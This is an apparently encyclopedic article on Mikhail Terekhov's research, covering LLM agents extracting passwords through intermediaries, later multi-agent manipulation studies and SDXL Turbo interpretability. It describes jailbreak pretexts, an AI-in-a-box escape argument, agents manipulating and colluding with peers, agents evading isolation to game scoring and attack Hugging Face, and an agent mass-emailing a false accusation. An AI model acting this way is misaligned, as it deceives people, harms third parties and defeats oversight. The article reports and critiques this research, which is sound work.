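# Mikhail Terekhov's research on language-model agents, image-model interpretability and pluralistic alignment

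## Mikhail Terekhov's career and the background to the work

Mikhail Terekhov is a machine-learning researcher who did doctoral work at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and took part in MATS, an AI safety research programme. Terekhov's joint work includes a 2023 experiment in which language models tried to extract a secret from one another, a 2024 study of the internal workings of an image generator, and a 2024 workshop on aligning AI with people whose values differ. Other papers deal with quantum measurement and investment portfolios. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error.

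### Career

EPFL lists Terekhov as a doctoral assistant, a PhD student employed by the university, on its page for the CLAIRE team, the research group of tenure-track assistant professor Caglar Gulcehre. The team page is undated and probably old, because EPFL's directory page for Gulcehre now lists Terekhov among past doctoral students, with the year 2026, presumably when the doctorate ended. The directory page gives Gulcehre's role as "codirector", so somebody else shared the supervision, but the entry doesn't name that person. Searches up to December 2026 found no thesis under Terekhov's name and no announcement of a later post.

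MATS pairs people who are new to research on AI alignment, governance and security with experienced mentors. Each cohort spends 12 weeks in Berkeley, California, and some participants continue for another six to twelve months in London. MATS names Terekhov as its fellow on the web page for a paper by Terekhov, Gulcehre, Vivek Hebbar and Joe Benton. It does not give Terekhov's cohort or mentor there, and co-authorship alone does not show who the mentor was.

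### Language models, agents and jailbreaks

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, adjusting the numbers a little at a time so that the fragment that came next gets a higher probability. To generate text, such as a chatbot's answer, the software repeatedly picks a fragment according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

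Whoever deploys the model can put instructions before the conversation, so the same model can be a tutor in one product and a booking clerk in another. The model becomes an agent when the instructions give it a role and a goal and the surrounding software lets it send messages or use tools such as a web browser. The software adds the result of each action to the model's input as text, and the model produces the next action. The messages can go to a second agent, so two models may hold a long conversation that no human reads.

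Jailbreaking a model means getting it to do or reveal something against its developers' training or its deployer's instructions. This is possible because the model receives the deployer's instructions and the attacker's messages as one stream of text, and nothing in the model's computation guarantees that it will follow the deployer. Developers can train a model to favour the deployer's instructions, but this only creates a strong tendency, so an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works.

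Large AI companies commonly hide a model's step-by-step reasoning by giving it to customers as encrypted blocks. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can read this reasoning without attacking the best-protected model. They passed a block from a strong model to a weaker, less protected model from the same company, which decoded it and printed the contents. Developers had left many such blocks in public code repositories, and the team recovered 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials from 315,320 of them.

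### Alignment and training on preferences

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend. A very capable system can still pursue the wrong thing, and bad behaviour can spread in ways nobody asked for. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure computer code without telling the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans and gave malicious advice. The wider misbehaviour did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the context of the request must have made the difference.

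A model fresh from text prediction continues text, and a good continuation of a question may be another question. Developers therefore train it further, commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developers then train a separate network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

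1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Finally the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

This last step is reinforcement learning proper. *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* (Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2025), a finance paper that Terekhov co-wrote, gives the standard definition, in which an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. "Agent" has an older and wider sense in this field, covering any program that chooses actions, whether or not it handles language. Proximal policy optimisation,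 a widely used algorithm, limits how much a single update can change the policy, because large changes tend to destabilise training.

However, human preferences are an imperfect target. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023) tested five leading assistants on four kinds of writing task and found that all five tended to tell users what they already believed. In the preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. Pushing a model towards a higher reward-model score therefore sometimes made it less truthful.

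The score is also a single number, which would be a problem even if every rater were honest and well informed. If half the raters want blunt answers and the other half dislike them, the reward model learns something close to a tie, which hides the disagreement. Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024), in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, worked on training with several separate rewards. They observe that single-reward methods already have practical uses, including language modelling, while researchers still mostly evaluate multi-reward methods on toy problems.

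### The papers in order of date

The earliest relevant paper is *Second-order Jailbreaks* (2023), the experiment on language models manipulating one another. It appeared at a workshop on multi-agent security at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. ML Anthology lists Terekhov as the first of five authors, followed by Romain Graux, Eduardo Neville, Denis Rosset and Gabin Kolly.

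In June 2024, Lumbreras, Terekhov and Tomamichel released *Learning pure quantum states (almost) without regret*, a quantum physics paper on how to learn the state of a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, from a supply of identical copies while disturbing them as little as possible. Each measurement gives a yes or a no and generally disturbs the copy. A measurement aligned with the true state hardly disturbs it, but the right direction is unknown at the start. The paper carries the same EPFL email address as the multi-objective one, which indicates that this is the same Terekhov despite the distant subject.

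Regret is the total penalty over all T copies. For a pure state, one with no randomness mixed in, each measurement adds one minus the overlap between the true state and the chosen direction. A simple plan uses some copies to make a good estimate and measures the rest along it. At best, its regret grows like the square root of T, and its final estimate is worse than the same number of copies could have given. The paper's method instead keeps a region of plausible states, measures along directions at the far ends of that region, and shrinks it after each batch. This works because results become almost predictable near the true state, so the method can weight those measurements heavily. Regret then grows only like the square of the logarithm of T. With a million copies, ignoring constants, that is about 190 instead of 1,000.

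The multi-objective paper followed in July 2024, with Terekhov as the first of two authors. His page on the bibliographic site csauthors.net also dates *Unpacking SDXL Turbo* to 2024. That study applied sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a larger network's internal signals into simpler parts, to an image generator. The NeurIPS workshop on pluralistic alignment, which is about serving people with different values, took place the same year.

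The finance paper dates from February 2025 and has six authors, with Terekhov apparently third. Four of them list an affiliation with the insurer AXA. Karzanov and colleagues wanted to improve on a traditional portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds. Their program divides money among shares, government bonds and the traditional mix itself, and recalculates the split every two trading days. During training, it is penalized by the amount of return it lost compared with the choice of an "Oracle" that can see the next 14 business days. Charging full trading fees from the start obscured this signal, so they raised the fees in steps. Because markets are noisy and a single run could succeed by luck, they trained 20 separate agents for each period. They report that the method improved on the traditional mix on average. A version rewarded for returns alone did well on the training data but failed to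 find profitable strategies on new data.

Papers of 2025 concern the oversight of untrusted AI agents.

The quantum and finance papers have more in common with Terekhov's other work than their titles suggest. Both are about learners that must act well while still learning, and both measure performance by how much the learner loses compared with the best available choice. On Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, Terekhov's profile lists reinforcement learning, multi-objective reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as interests.

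### Workshop papers and joint authorship

*Second-order Jailbreaks* is a NeurIPS workshop paper, so its acceptance is weaker evidence that anyone checked the experiments closely than acceptance at the main conference would be. The main conference sends each submission to several reviewers, lets the authors reply, has a more senior reviewer weigh the result, and rejects most submissions. A workshop is a meeting on a narrower subject, usually a day long, that researchers run alongside the conference. Its organisers arrange their own reviewing. Practice varies, but they tend to ask for shorter papers, welcome early results, accept a larger share of submissions, and let authors submit a fuller version elsewhere. Acceptance shows that some specialists thought the work worth discussing, but readers have to judge the experiments on what the paper reports.

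Publication lists can also omit workshop papers. The csauthors.net list of Terekhov's papers covers 2023 to 2025 and does not include this one. Most of its entries are preprints, which authors post publicly before or without formal review, and some may well have reviewed versions elsewhere.

Terekhov has published almost no personal opinion. His Hugging Face profile lists research interests but no views, which leaves the joint papers, and those support only modest inferences. In machine learning the first author has usually done the largest share of the work, so his first place on *Second-order Jailbreaks* and on the multi-objective paper suggests he had a leading part in both. The author order on the quantum paper is weaker evidence, because the three names are in alphabetical order, a common convention in theoretical fields.

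The subjects researchers work on are also weak evidence of what they care about. Doctoral students often work on questions that a supervisor or an outside partner brings, so a paper written largely with AXA staff doesn't tell us much about whether its EPFL authors care about portfolios. Co-authors also may not agree equally with every sentence in a paper. *Second-order Jailbreaks* ends its abstract with a call for more research on the security of communicating language models. All five authors signed the paper, but nobody outside the group can tell which of them wanted to include that call.

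## 2023: an experiment on language models manipulating one another

*Second-order Jailbreaks* began as a weekend project at a hackathon on systems made of several AI agents. Apart Research, an organisation that runs short research competitions on AI safety, held the event at the end of September 2023. Its announcement, *Multi-Agent Security Hackathon*, offered $1,200 in prizes and the chance of advice and co-authorship from established researchers. Terekhov and the four co-authors opened their code repository, romaingrx's *second-order-jailbreak* (2023), on 30 September, and their four-page report is dated October 2023.

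Christian Schroeder de Witt, who gave the hackathon's introductory talk, also helped organise the NeurIPS workshop that accepted the paper. The schedule for the workshop, *Multi-Agent Security*, lists a ten-minute afternoon slot for the five authors. Other hackathon teams worked on related questions. In *Jailbreaking is Incentivized in LLM-LLM Interactions*, Sheshadri, Brinkmann and Levoso studied two models haggling over a price, where either can gain by exploiting a weakness in the other.

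Most jailbreaks at the time involved a person typing to a model. Terekhov's team replaced the person with a second model, a setup they call a first-order jailbreak. They then put a third model between the two, which they call a second-order jailbreak.

### The two games

In the two-agent game, the defender's instructions contain a password of eight random letters, and the attacker has to find it. The attacker's instructions describe it as a cunning security specialist, allow it to lie and stress that it must succeed. It wins by writing a code word followed by the password. In the hard version, the defender's instructions forbid it to reveal the password. The easy version omits that sentence, though the defender is still told that the password is secret. In both versions, the defender has to keep talking.

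The experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, at the time OpenAI's stronger and weaker chat models, and a compressed copy of Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone could download. On the code page, romaingrx's *Second-Order-Jailbreak*, the team states that it tried every combination of attacker and defender. The table there has nine rows, but it lists GPT-3.5 against itself twice and omits GPT-3.5 attacking GPT-4, probably because of a typing error.

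In the three-agent game, the attacker could write only to an intermediary, which didn't have the password and carried messages to and from the defender. GPT-4 was always the attacker, GPT-3.5 was always the intermediary, and the defender, which had the password, was either GPT-3.5 or Mistral. The game ended when the attacker obtained the password or after 50 prompts.

The team gave the intermediary one of three roles. The curious intermediary has the goal of learning the password too, and its instructions describe the attacker as a source of ideas for getting it. The neutral one is told to relay messages between the two sides, and its instructions don't mention a password. The defensive one is told that there is a password and that it must not let the attacker learn it.

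### Results and tactics

The hackathon version of *Second-order Jailbreaks* shows its success rates in bar charts, and the text gives only their ranking. In the two-agent game, stronger models got the password more easily. Defenders gave it away much more readily when they hadn't been told to keep it, but even when they had, a strong attacker could still learn it through indirect questions.

In the three-agent game, GPT-4 extracted the password even through an intermediary instructed to prevent this, which is the workshop abstract's main claim. A curious intermediary helped the attacker on average. But when GPT-3.5 held the password, GPT-4 was much less successful at getting it through a neutral intermediary. This is odd because a messenger with no stake in the matter might be expected to pass requests along. The authors call the result somewhat surprising and don't explain it. The neutral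 intermediary didn't know the conversation was about a password, so it may have lost the point of a carefully worded request when rephrasing it.

It is also unclear how much these results are due to chance. An example command on the code page appears to run 20 conversations of ten steps each. If the team ran 20 conversations for every pairing, a measured success rate of 50% would be compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%, so only large differences between bars would be meaningful.

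The attacker mostly relied on pretexts. It posed as a security auditor or as an expert working on a new algorithm, and it claimed that the matter was urgent. Much of this came from its instructions, which made it a security specialist. The version for the defensive intermediary also told the attacker that it had very little time, so the urgency was partly real. That version ruled out asking for the password letter by letter because it would take too long. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 could carry out a deception when told to get a secret by any means, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have lied without such instructions.

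The authors also had GPT-4 read each conversation and rate the attacker from 1 to 10 on honesty, persuasion and straightforwardness. GPT-4 summarised the attacker's technique in a line and judged whether the attack had worked, which helped the team pick out the most interesting conversations. On average, it rated the attacker as persuasive but less honest. The ratings generally matched the authors' impressions in the cases they checked. Ratings of straightforwardness varied widely, and the authors suspect they had defined the term badly.

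These ratings are the weakest part of the study. GPT-4 often judged conversations in which it was also the attacker, and a model may well rate its own style of argument highly. The judge could also see how each conversation ended, so it would probably rate an attacker that got the password as more persuasive. A sample of conversations rated by people who did not know the outcome would have been a better check.

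### The distributed-privilege argument

In discussions of AI safety, an AI "in a box" is one that can affect the world only by exchanging text with its operators, and the worry is that it will talk somebody into letting it out. One precaution is what the authors call "distributed privilege", where the operator who talks to the AI can't release it but knows someone who can. The authors regard the results of the three-agent game as early evidence that an advanced AI could get out anyway.

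In the game, the attacker represents the AI, the intermediary the operator, and the defender the person with the key. The intermediary doesn't have the password, so the attacker must work through it to get the password from the defender. GPT-4 managed this at least some of the time even when the intermediary was unwilling, so the separation alone did not protect the password.

However, the rules favoured the attacker. Neither the defender nor the intermediary could end the conversation, while a human operator who becomes suspicious can stop replying or call a colleague. Both models could withhold the password, so the game tests whether they can keep a secret under long questioning by someone they cannot send away. That is a fair test of a chatbot that has to answer every message, but a poor model of people guarding a dangerous machine, who would presumably have orders to stop at the first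 sign of trouble.

A password is also easier to get than a release, because someone can reveal it in a paraphrase without deciding to, and the attacker has then won. Releasing an AI requires someone to act, and they may have time to think first.

Comparisons between the three roles are shaky because the attacker's instructions and the order of turns also changed. The team worded the attacker's instructions more strongly in the three-agent game, to make success possible at all, and then adjusted them for the curious and neutral intermediaries. The curious intermediary could choose whom to address, so it could question the defender several times before going back to the attacker. The other two were told to follow a fixed cycle. If every message counted towards the limit of 50, that cycle left the attacker only about twelve attempts. Any of these differences could explain the gap between the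 curious and neutral intermediaries. For similar reasons, comparing the two games can't show how much protection an intermediary adds.

The three-agent game also does not show that a more capable attacker is more dangerous when it acts through an intermediary. GPT-4 was the only attacker, and it always faced weaker models. A run with GPT-3.5 as the attacker would have helped to show whether capability mattered. A run with GPT-4 as the intermediary would have been closer to a careful design, since it would not have used the weakest available model to guard against the strongest.

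The experiment still shows that an order in a weaker model's instructions is not a dependable barrier. This was worth showing in 2023, when many products relied on little else. Defences that combined instructions with filters also proved vulnerable in a 2024 contest, where people tried to extract secrets from language models protected by other teams. According to *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024), the organisers accepted 44 defences, and 35 teams broke at least one of them across 137,063 chats.

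### How much the wording mattered

A separate set of tests gives another reason for caution about the 2023 results. Researchers asked five OpenAI models to play a character who has learned a secret password, and counted how often the character kept it secret. In the basic version, another character asks the model to repeat what it was told, which would reveal the password. The researchers then made small changes, such as adding an earlier question or renaming the characters. They ran each version 30 times.

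| Version | GPT-3.5 kept the secret | GPT-4 kept the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect request only | 50% | 100% |
| Direct request, refused, then the indirect one | 10% | 63% |
| Question about the time, then the indirect request | 80% | 100% |
| Indirect request only, characters renamed | 0% | 100% |
| Direct request, refused, then the indirect one, characters renamed | 73% | 33% |

A harmless question about the time made GPT-3.5 much better at keeping the secret. The researchers' favoured explanation is that an ordinary question makes the text look like a conversation between sensible people, while a request the character has just refused makes it look like a story about someone who falls for a trick. In the direct-then-indirect version, changing the names from Alice, Bob and Charlie to Jane, Mark and Luke reversed the order of the two models, so that the weaker model kept the secret more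 than twice as often as the stronger one. The researchers had no explanation for the effect of the names.

Terekhov's team also called its players Alice, Bob and Charlie, and the report gives one wording for each defender and intermediary role. In the two-agent game, both sets of instructions contain a sentence that names the wrong player. The models or roles might have ranked differently under another wording. The finding that a password can leak through a defensive intermediary is more reliable, because one clear success is enough to establish it.

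### Agents influencing other agents in 2025 and 2026

All three models are long obsolete, so their exact success rates matter little now. Later experiments use newer models and give the agents tools, which means a successful manipulation can lead to an action.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) is the closest successor to the three-agent game. The researchers built five simulated workplaces, including a travel agency and a small software company, in which several agents divide up the work. One agent has secret orders to bring about a harmful action that it cannot carry out itself, so it has to manipulate a colleague while appearing to do its normal job. The researchers tested 238 such actions, with each agent in turn as the traitor. They counted an action as a success if at least one traitor brought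 it about, which raises the success rates. These ranged from 40% to 82% depending on the model.

The attack often had a higher success rate with larger models. It worked 68% of the time with a small version of Meta's Llama and 82% with a large one. But the traitor always ran on the same model as its victims, so a larger model may have been a better manipulator, an easier victim, or both. Qwen3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, had the lowest overall rate, though the attack worked 95% of the time in the travel agency, compared with 13% when agents were debating a question.

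Nöther and colleagues also added a guardian agent that reads the other agents' messages and shuts the system down if it detects an attack. This cut the attacks' success rate by 27% for GPT-4.1 and by 63% for a model from Mistral, with no significant loss of quality when there was no traitor. The guardian does much the same job as the defensive intermediary of 2023, with the important difference that it can end the conversation. Terekhov's 2025 papers on overseeing untrusted agents address a related task.

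In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a live server instead of in simulations. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to trick six agents that had email accounts, a shared chat server and control of their own computers. One researcher persuaded an agent named Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and store a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of these, agents were supposed to get other agents to shut down, so Ash sent another agent a manipulative email. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and shared the link with a third agent without being asked.

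This was a second-order attack in practice, because a person reached other agents through one that those agents had reason to trust. In a later test, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and reported an invented emergency involving a dangerous man. Ash emailed the accusation to all its contacts. It also tried to post the accusation on a social network for AI agents, and failed only because its account was suspended for an unrelated reason.

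Another agent refused to publish a fake system announcement with hidden instructions for other agents. It also resisted more than 14 variations of a separate attack that used fake administrator tags and role-play to try to get restricted technical information. Two agents named Doug and Mira received the same suspicious request to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later discussed this, Doug warned Mira that the requests fitted a pattern of manipulation, and Mira agreed to stop complying. They had been reminded to check their email, but nobody had asked them to discuss the requests.

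A third case makes the resistance look less reliable. Doug and Mira rejected an email whose sender claimed to be their owner and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right to reject it, but they checked by asking the account that had supposedly been taken over, and each treated the other's agreement as confirmation. Ash ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This may explain part of the difference in their behaviour, but Shapira and colleagues did not run the same tests on both models. Their cases show that these behaviours can occur but don't establish how often.

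Some of the old pretexts work less well on newer models. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) used an automated search for weaknesses in agents and recorded the approaches that failed. Forged approvals and invented conversation history failed against Kimi K2.6, which checked the source and purpose of requests. Another model accepted a false story about maintenance work but stopped before the harmful step.

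Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested whether models detect lies from another agent. A model had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the model was not warned about this. The reports overlapped, so comparing them carefully could reveal contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while the newer Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The lies were scripted, which made the test easier than facing an attacker that adapts to its victim.

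Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option and only one member knew each decisive fact. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Agents that distrust any claim made by only one member would resist a liar better but do worse on this task.

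Agents can also draw one another into harmful behaviour with no attacker present. In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a security test in which the company had meant to keep them apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automated scoring. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part to help their peers. Some acted as recruiters, pressing others to run experiments that put their own tasks at risk. OpenAI staff later disclosed that agents had been cooperating for months before the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret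 notes for months*).

It is hard to tell how much of this was persuasion. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have encouraged behaviour that had already begun. OpenAI attributes part of it to training in which agents learn to work under another agent's direction, which seems to have made them quick to defer. Anderson also describes an espionage campaign, disclosed in November 2025, that resembles the 2023 game more closely. A hacking group had Claude break the operation into harmless-looking tasks and give them to other copies of Claude, which carried them out without seeing the whole operation.

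## 2024 to 2025: sparse autoencoders applied to an image generator

In *Unpacking SDXL Turbo*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied the internal signals of a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. They split these signals into thousands of simpler parts, many of which correspond to things a person can name, such as sunglasses or knitting. Strengthening or weakening these parts changed the picture. Terekhov is third of the six authors, all at EPFL. The paper gives Viacheslav Surkov as its contact and doesn't list individual contributions, so Terekhov's share of the work is unknown. The team later expanded the paper and retitled it *One-Step is Enough*.

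### From noise to a picture

SDXL Turbo, the generator in the study, is a diffusion model. To train one, developers mix random noise into real pictures and adjust a neural network until it can remove the noise. At noise level t, the network receives

x_t = α_t · x_0 + σ_t · noise,

where x_0 is the real picture and α_t and σ_t set the proportions. At the highest level almost nothing of the picture remains. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and runs the network, usually many times, removing some noise at each step.

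A separate network turns the prompt into lists of numbers. Parts of the generator called cross-attention layers combine these with the unfinished picture, so noise is more likely to become a sloth if the prompt mentions one. The generator works on a compressed version of the picture to save computation, and another network expands the result into pixels at the end.

SDXL Turbo derives from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which usually takes 20 to 50 steps. SDXL Turbo's developers trained it to get similar results in one to four. This makes it easier to study, because in a single step each part of the network runs only once, and researchers can trace a difference in the picture to a change they made in one place. Over 25 steps, every part would run 25 times on a changing picture, and an early change would affect everything after it.

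### Why single neurons are hard to read

The activation of a part of the network is the list of numbers that part produces for a given input, one from each neuron. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, a particular mixture of neurons. With d neurons, only d directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but far more can be nearly so. Surkov and colleagues cite a lower bound of e^(dε²/8) directions if any two may overlap by up to ε. For their activations, which have 1,280 numbers, the bound is about 1.8 million directions at an overlap of up to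 0.3. These overlaps cause interference when many concepts are present at once, so the scheme works only if each input involves few of them. Each neuron contributes to many directions and therefore seems to respond to unrelated things.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network for recovering those directions. It has a dictionary of features, each of which is one direction. For an activation h, the encoder gives every feature a score:

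s = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_act)).

W_enc is a table of learned weights with one row per feature, and the two b terms are learned offsets. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, which is the sparsity rule. ReLU then sets any negative scores to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the features, each multiplied by its score:

h′ = W_dec s + b_pre.

The columns of W_dec are the features. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to reduce the loss

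L = ‖h − h′‖² + (1/32)‖h − h′_aux‖².

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second measures how well up to 256 dead features, those that have scored zero on the last 10 million training examples, could rebuild the activation on their own. Because of this second term, training keeps adjusting dead features until they become useful, and none were dead at the end.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Leaving out the offsets, each score is the dot product of a feature and the activation, so the scores are 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. With k = 1, the autoencoder keeps only the top score and rebuilds the activation exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Keeping all three scores would give (6, 8), twice the activation. Without (0.6, 0.8) in the dictionary, the best single score would give (0, 4),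 with a squared error of 9. Training therefore tends to place a feature along this direction if activations along it are common. Researchers hope that such recurring directions correspond to concepts.

SDXL Turbo has 11 blocks that bring in the prompt. The authors switched off each in turn and selected the four that mattered most to the picture: down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1. The names give their positions in the network, which shrinks the grid it works on and then enlarges it. The authors trained a separate autoencoder for each of these blocks on what the block adds to the signal passing through it. They generated pictures from 1.5 million captions in LAION-COCO, a public collection. Each picture yields a 16 × 16 grid of activations per block, for a total of 384 million training examples per block.

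They tried dictionaries of 640 and 5,120 features, with k set to 5, 10 or 20. Their case studies used 5,120 features and k = 10, so at most ten features describe each patch of the picture. With these settings, the autoencoder accounted for 74% of the variation in activations at down.2.1 and 59% at mid.0.

### Tests of the features

If a feature stands for one thing, the pictures that activate it most should resemble one another. For each feature, the authors drew ten pictures at random from the 5% that activated it most and compared them using CLIP, a network that measures how close pictures and texts are in meaning. The later version of the paper adds the same test for single neurons.

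| Block | Similarity for features | Similarity for neurons |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Random pictures scored 0.57 and pictures from the same prompt scored 0.89. The features' advantage over neurons is clear in down.2.1 and slight in mid.0. The first version of the paper reported lower scores for features, from 0.62 to 0.71, but random pictures also scored lower in that version, at 0.50, so the features' margin over random pictures hardly changed.

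For down.2.1, the authors had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each feature from pictures that activated it, with labels such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses". The similarity between a label and its feature's top pictures averaged 0.21, against 0.12 for random pictures. Pictures generated from the labels reached 0.25, so 0.21 is close to the practical maximum.

To test whether features affect the image, the researchers gave the generator an empty prompt and turned on one feature with all the others in the block off. The resulting pictures matched the feature's label at 0.19, almost as well as the top pictures, although GPT-4o had never seen them. This is the paper's best evidence that the features influence what the generator draws rather than merely correlate with it.

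They also strengthened or weakened features where they were already active, by adding β × score × feature to the block's signal. One test used a prompt for a professor sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. Setting β to −6 removed the string lights, the umbrellas or the sloth's cartoonish face, depending on the feature, and setting it to +6 made them more prominent. They changed the original signal directly because replacing it with the autoencoder's version would have altered the picture even without an edit.

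The features were less reliable at activating when they should. For each label in down.2.1, the authors generated pictures from the 100 captions closest to it in meaning. The feature was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures and covered more than 30% of the area in 27%. With random captions, it was active in 6%. The authors suspect that some labels were imprecise and that some pictures didn't follow the caption.

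### What each block does

Down.2.1 mainly affects composition, that is, which objects and people appear and how they are arranged. Up.0.1 handles colour, lighting and texture. One of its features turns an area bluer when weakened and more orange when strengthened. Up.0.0 adds local details such as buttons, collars and an animal's lower jaw, but only where they fit. With an empty prompt, its features produce abstract shapes.

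The role of mid.0 is unclear. Its features respond to things like the left side of a face or the left edge of the main object, so it may encode position, but changing them has little visible effect.

Users of the generator already called down.2.1 the "composition" block and up.0.1 the "style" block. What the study added was detail and measurements. When the authors strongly suppressed up.0.1 features, pixel colours changed by an average of 125 inside the active area and 27 outside it, on a scale that goes up to 765. For down.2.1 the figures were 148 and 116, so those edits affected the whole picture. (The table's caption gives inside and outside in the opposite order, but the authors' description of the results fits only this reading.)

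Other measurements are cruder. Pictures made with only up.0.1 features scored 0.20 for similarity to the word "texture", higher than the 0.18 for real photographs of textures. The blocks' roles overlap. Down.2.1 has features for anime and cartoon styles, and one up.0.1 feature adds or removes dogs' eyes. The authors suggest that down.2.1 sets the composition and the later blocks fill it in, but they studied each block separately and so did not test how the blocks work together.

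### Image editing and generators with many steps

Features learned from one-step pictures also work without further training over four steps, and over 25 in the original SDXL, which is the finding the later title refers to. Edits that start at the first step change the picture a lot, while edits that start later preserve more of it. Up.0.1 features start to take effect later than down.2.1 features, as one would expect if composition comes before style.

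Many-step generators need one adjustment. At each step they usually run once with the prompt and once without, then exaggerate the difference:

result = u + w(c − u),

where u is the output without the prompt, c the output with it, and w a weight above 1. Adding a tiger-texture feature to both runs produced no visible tiger texture, even at double strength. If a feature simply shifts an output by δ, adding it to both runs shifts the result by δ, while adding it only to the run with the prompt shifts it by wδ. Adding it there and subtracting it from the other run gives (2w − 1)δ. With w = 5, the three shifts are 1, 5 and 9 times δ. Surkov and colleagues found that the last option worked best.

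The expanded paper also includes a benchmark of nine kinds of edit, from replacing an object to changing the style. To turn a bunny into a pig, for example, the generator makes a picture of each from otherwise identical prompts. Software outlines the two animals and finds the features that differ most between them, then adds the pig's features to the bunny picture and subtracts the bunny's. The authors tried the same edits with neurons for comparison.

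Edits sometimes fail. When the authors deleted a laptop from a picture of a lion at a table, it reappeared elsewhere in the picture, which they describe as a frequent problem. The prompt still included a laptop, and the edit removed the features in only one place. The benchmark used autoencoders with k = 160, sixteen times as many features per patch as in the case studies. This probably makes edits more accurate, but a person would struggle to read a description that lists 160 features.

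### Larger image models and objections to the method

Surkov's team also trained an autoencoder on FLUX.1, a newer generator, and showed examples of successful edits. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) studied the same 12-billion-parameter generator using dictionaries of up to 64,000 features. They used Google's Gemini to label each feature from its top pictures, then to judge whether other pictures fitted the label. Features generally scored better than neurons, though a few neurons scored extremely well. Editing had limits similar to those of up.0.0. For example, an anime-style feature changed the result for "A cartoon" but not for "A person".

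One objection to sparse autoencoders is that the features depend on dictionary size. A larger dictionary tends to split a broad feature, say for dogs, into narrower ones for breeds, so the dictionary isn't a fixed inventory of the network's concepts. In the toy case, a dictionary with only (1, 0) and (0, 1) also rebuilds (3, 4) exactly if k = 2, so the error is no reason to prefer either description. Surkov and colleagues found that going from 640 to 5,120 features, with k = 10, raised the share of variation explained in down.2.1 from 63% to 74%. The larger dictionary is more accurate, but this doesn't show that it contains the same concepts in finer detail. A defender can reply that "dog" and "poodle" are both real categories, and that the right level of detail depends on the purpose. Surkov and colleagues also cite preliminary evidence that separately trained networks yield largely the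 same features.

The labels may make features seem more consistent than they are, because GPT-4o was asked for a short phrase that fitted most of the pictures and was told that some might not fit. Surkov and colleagues doubt that short captions capture most features, and found the labels for the other three blocks too poor to use. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can give plausible explanations even of untrained networks with random weights. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

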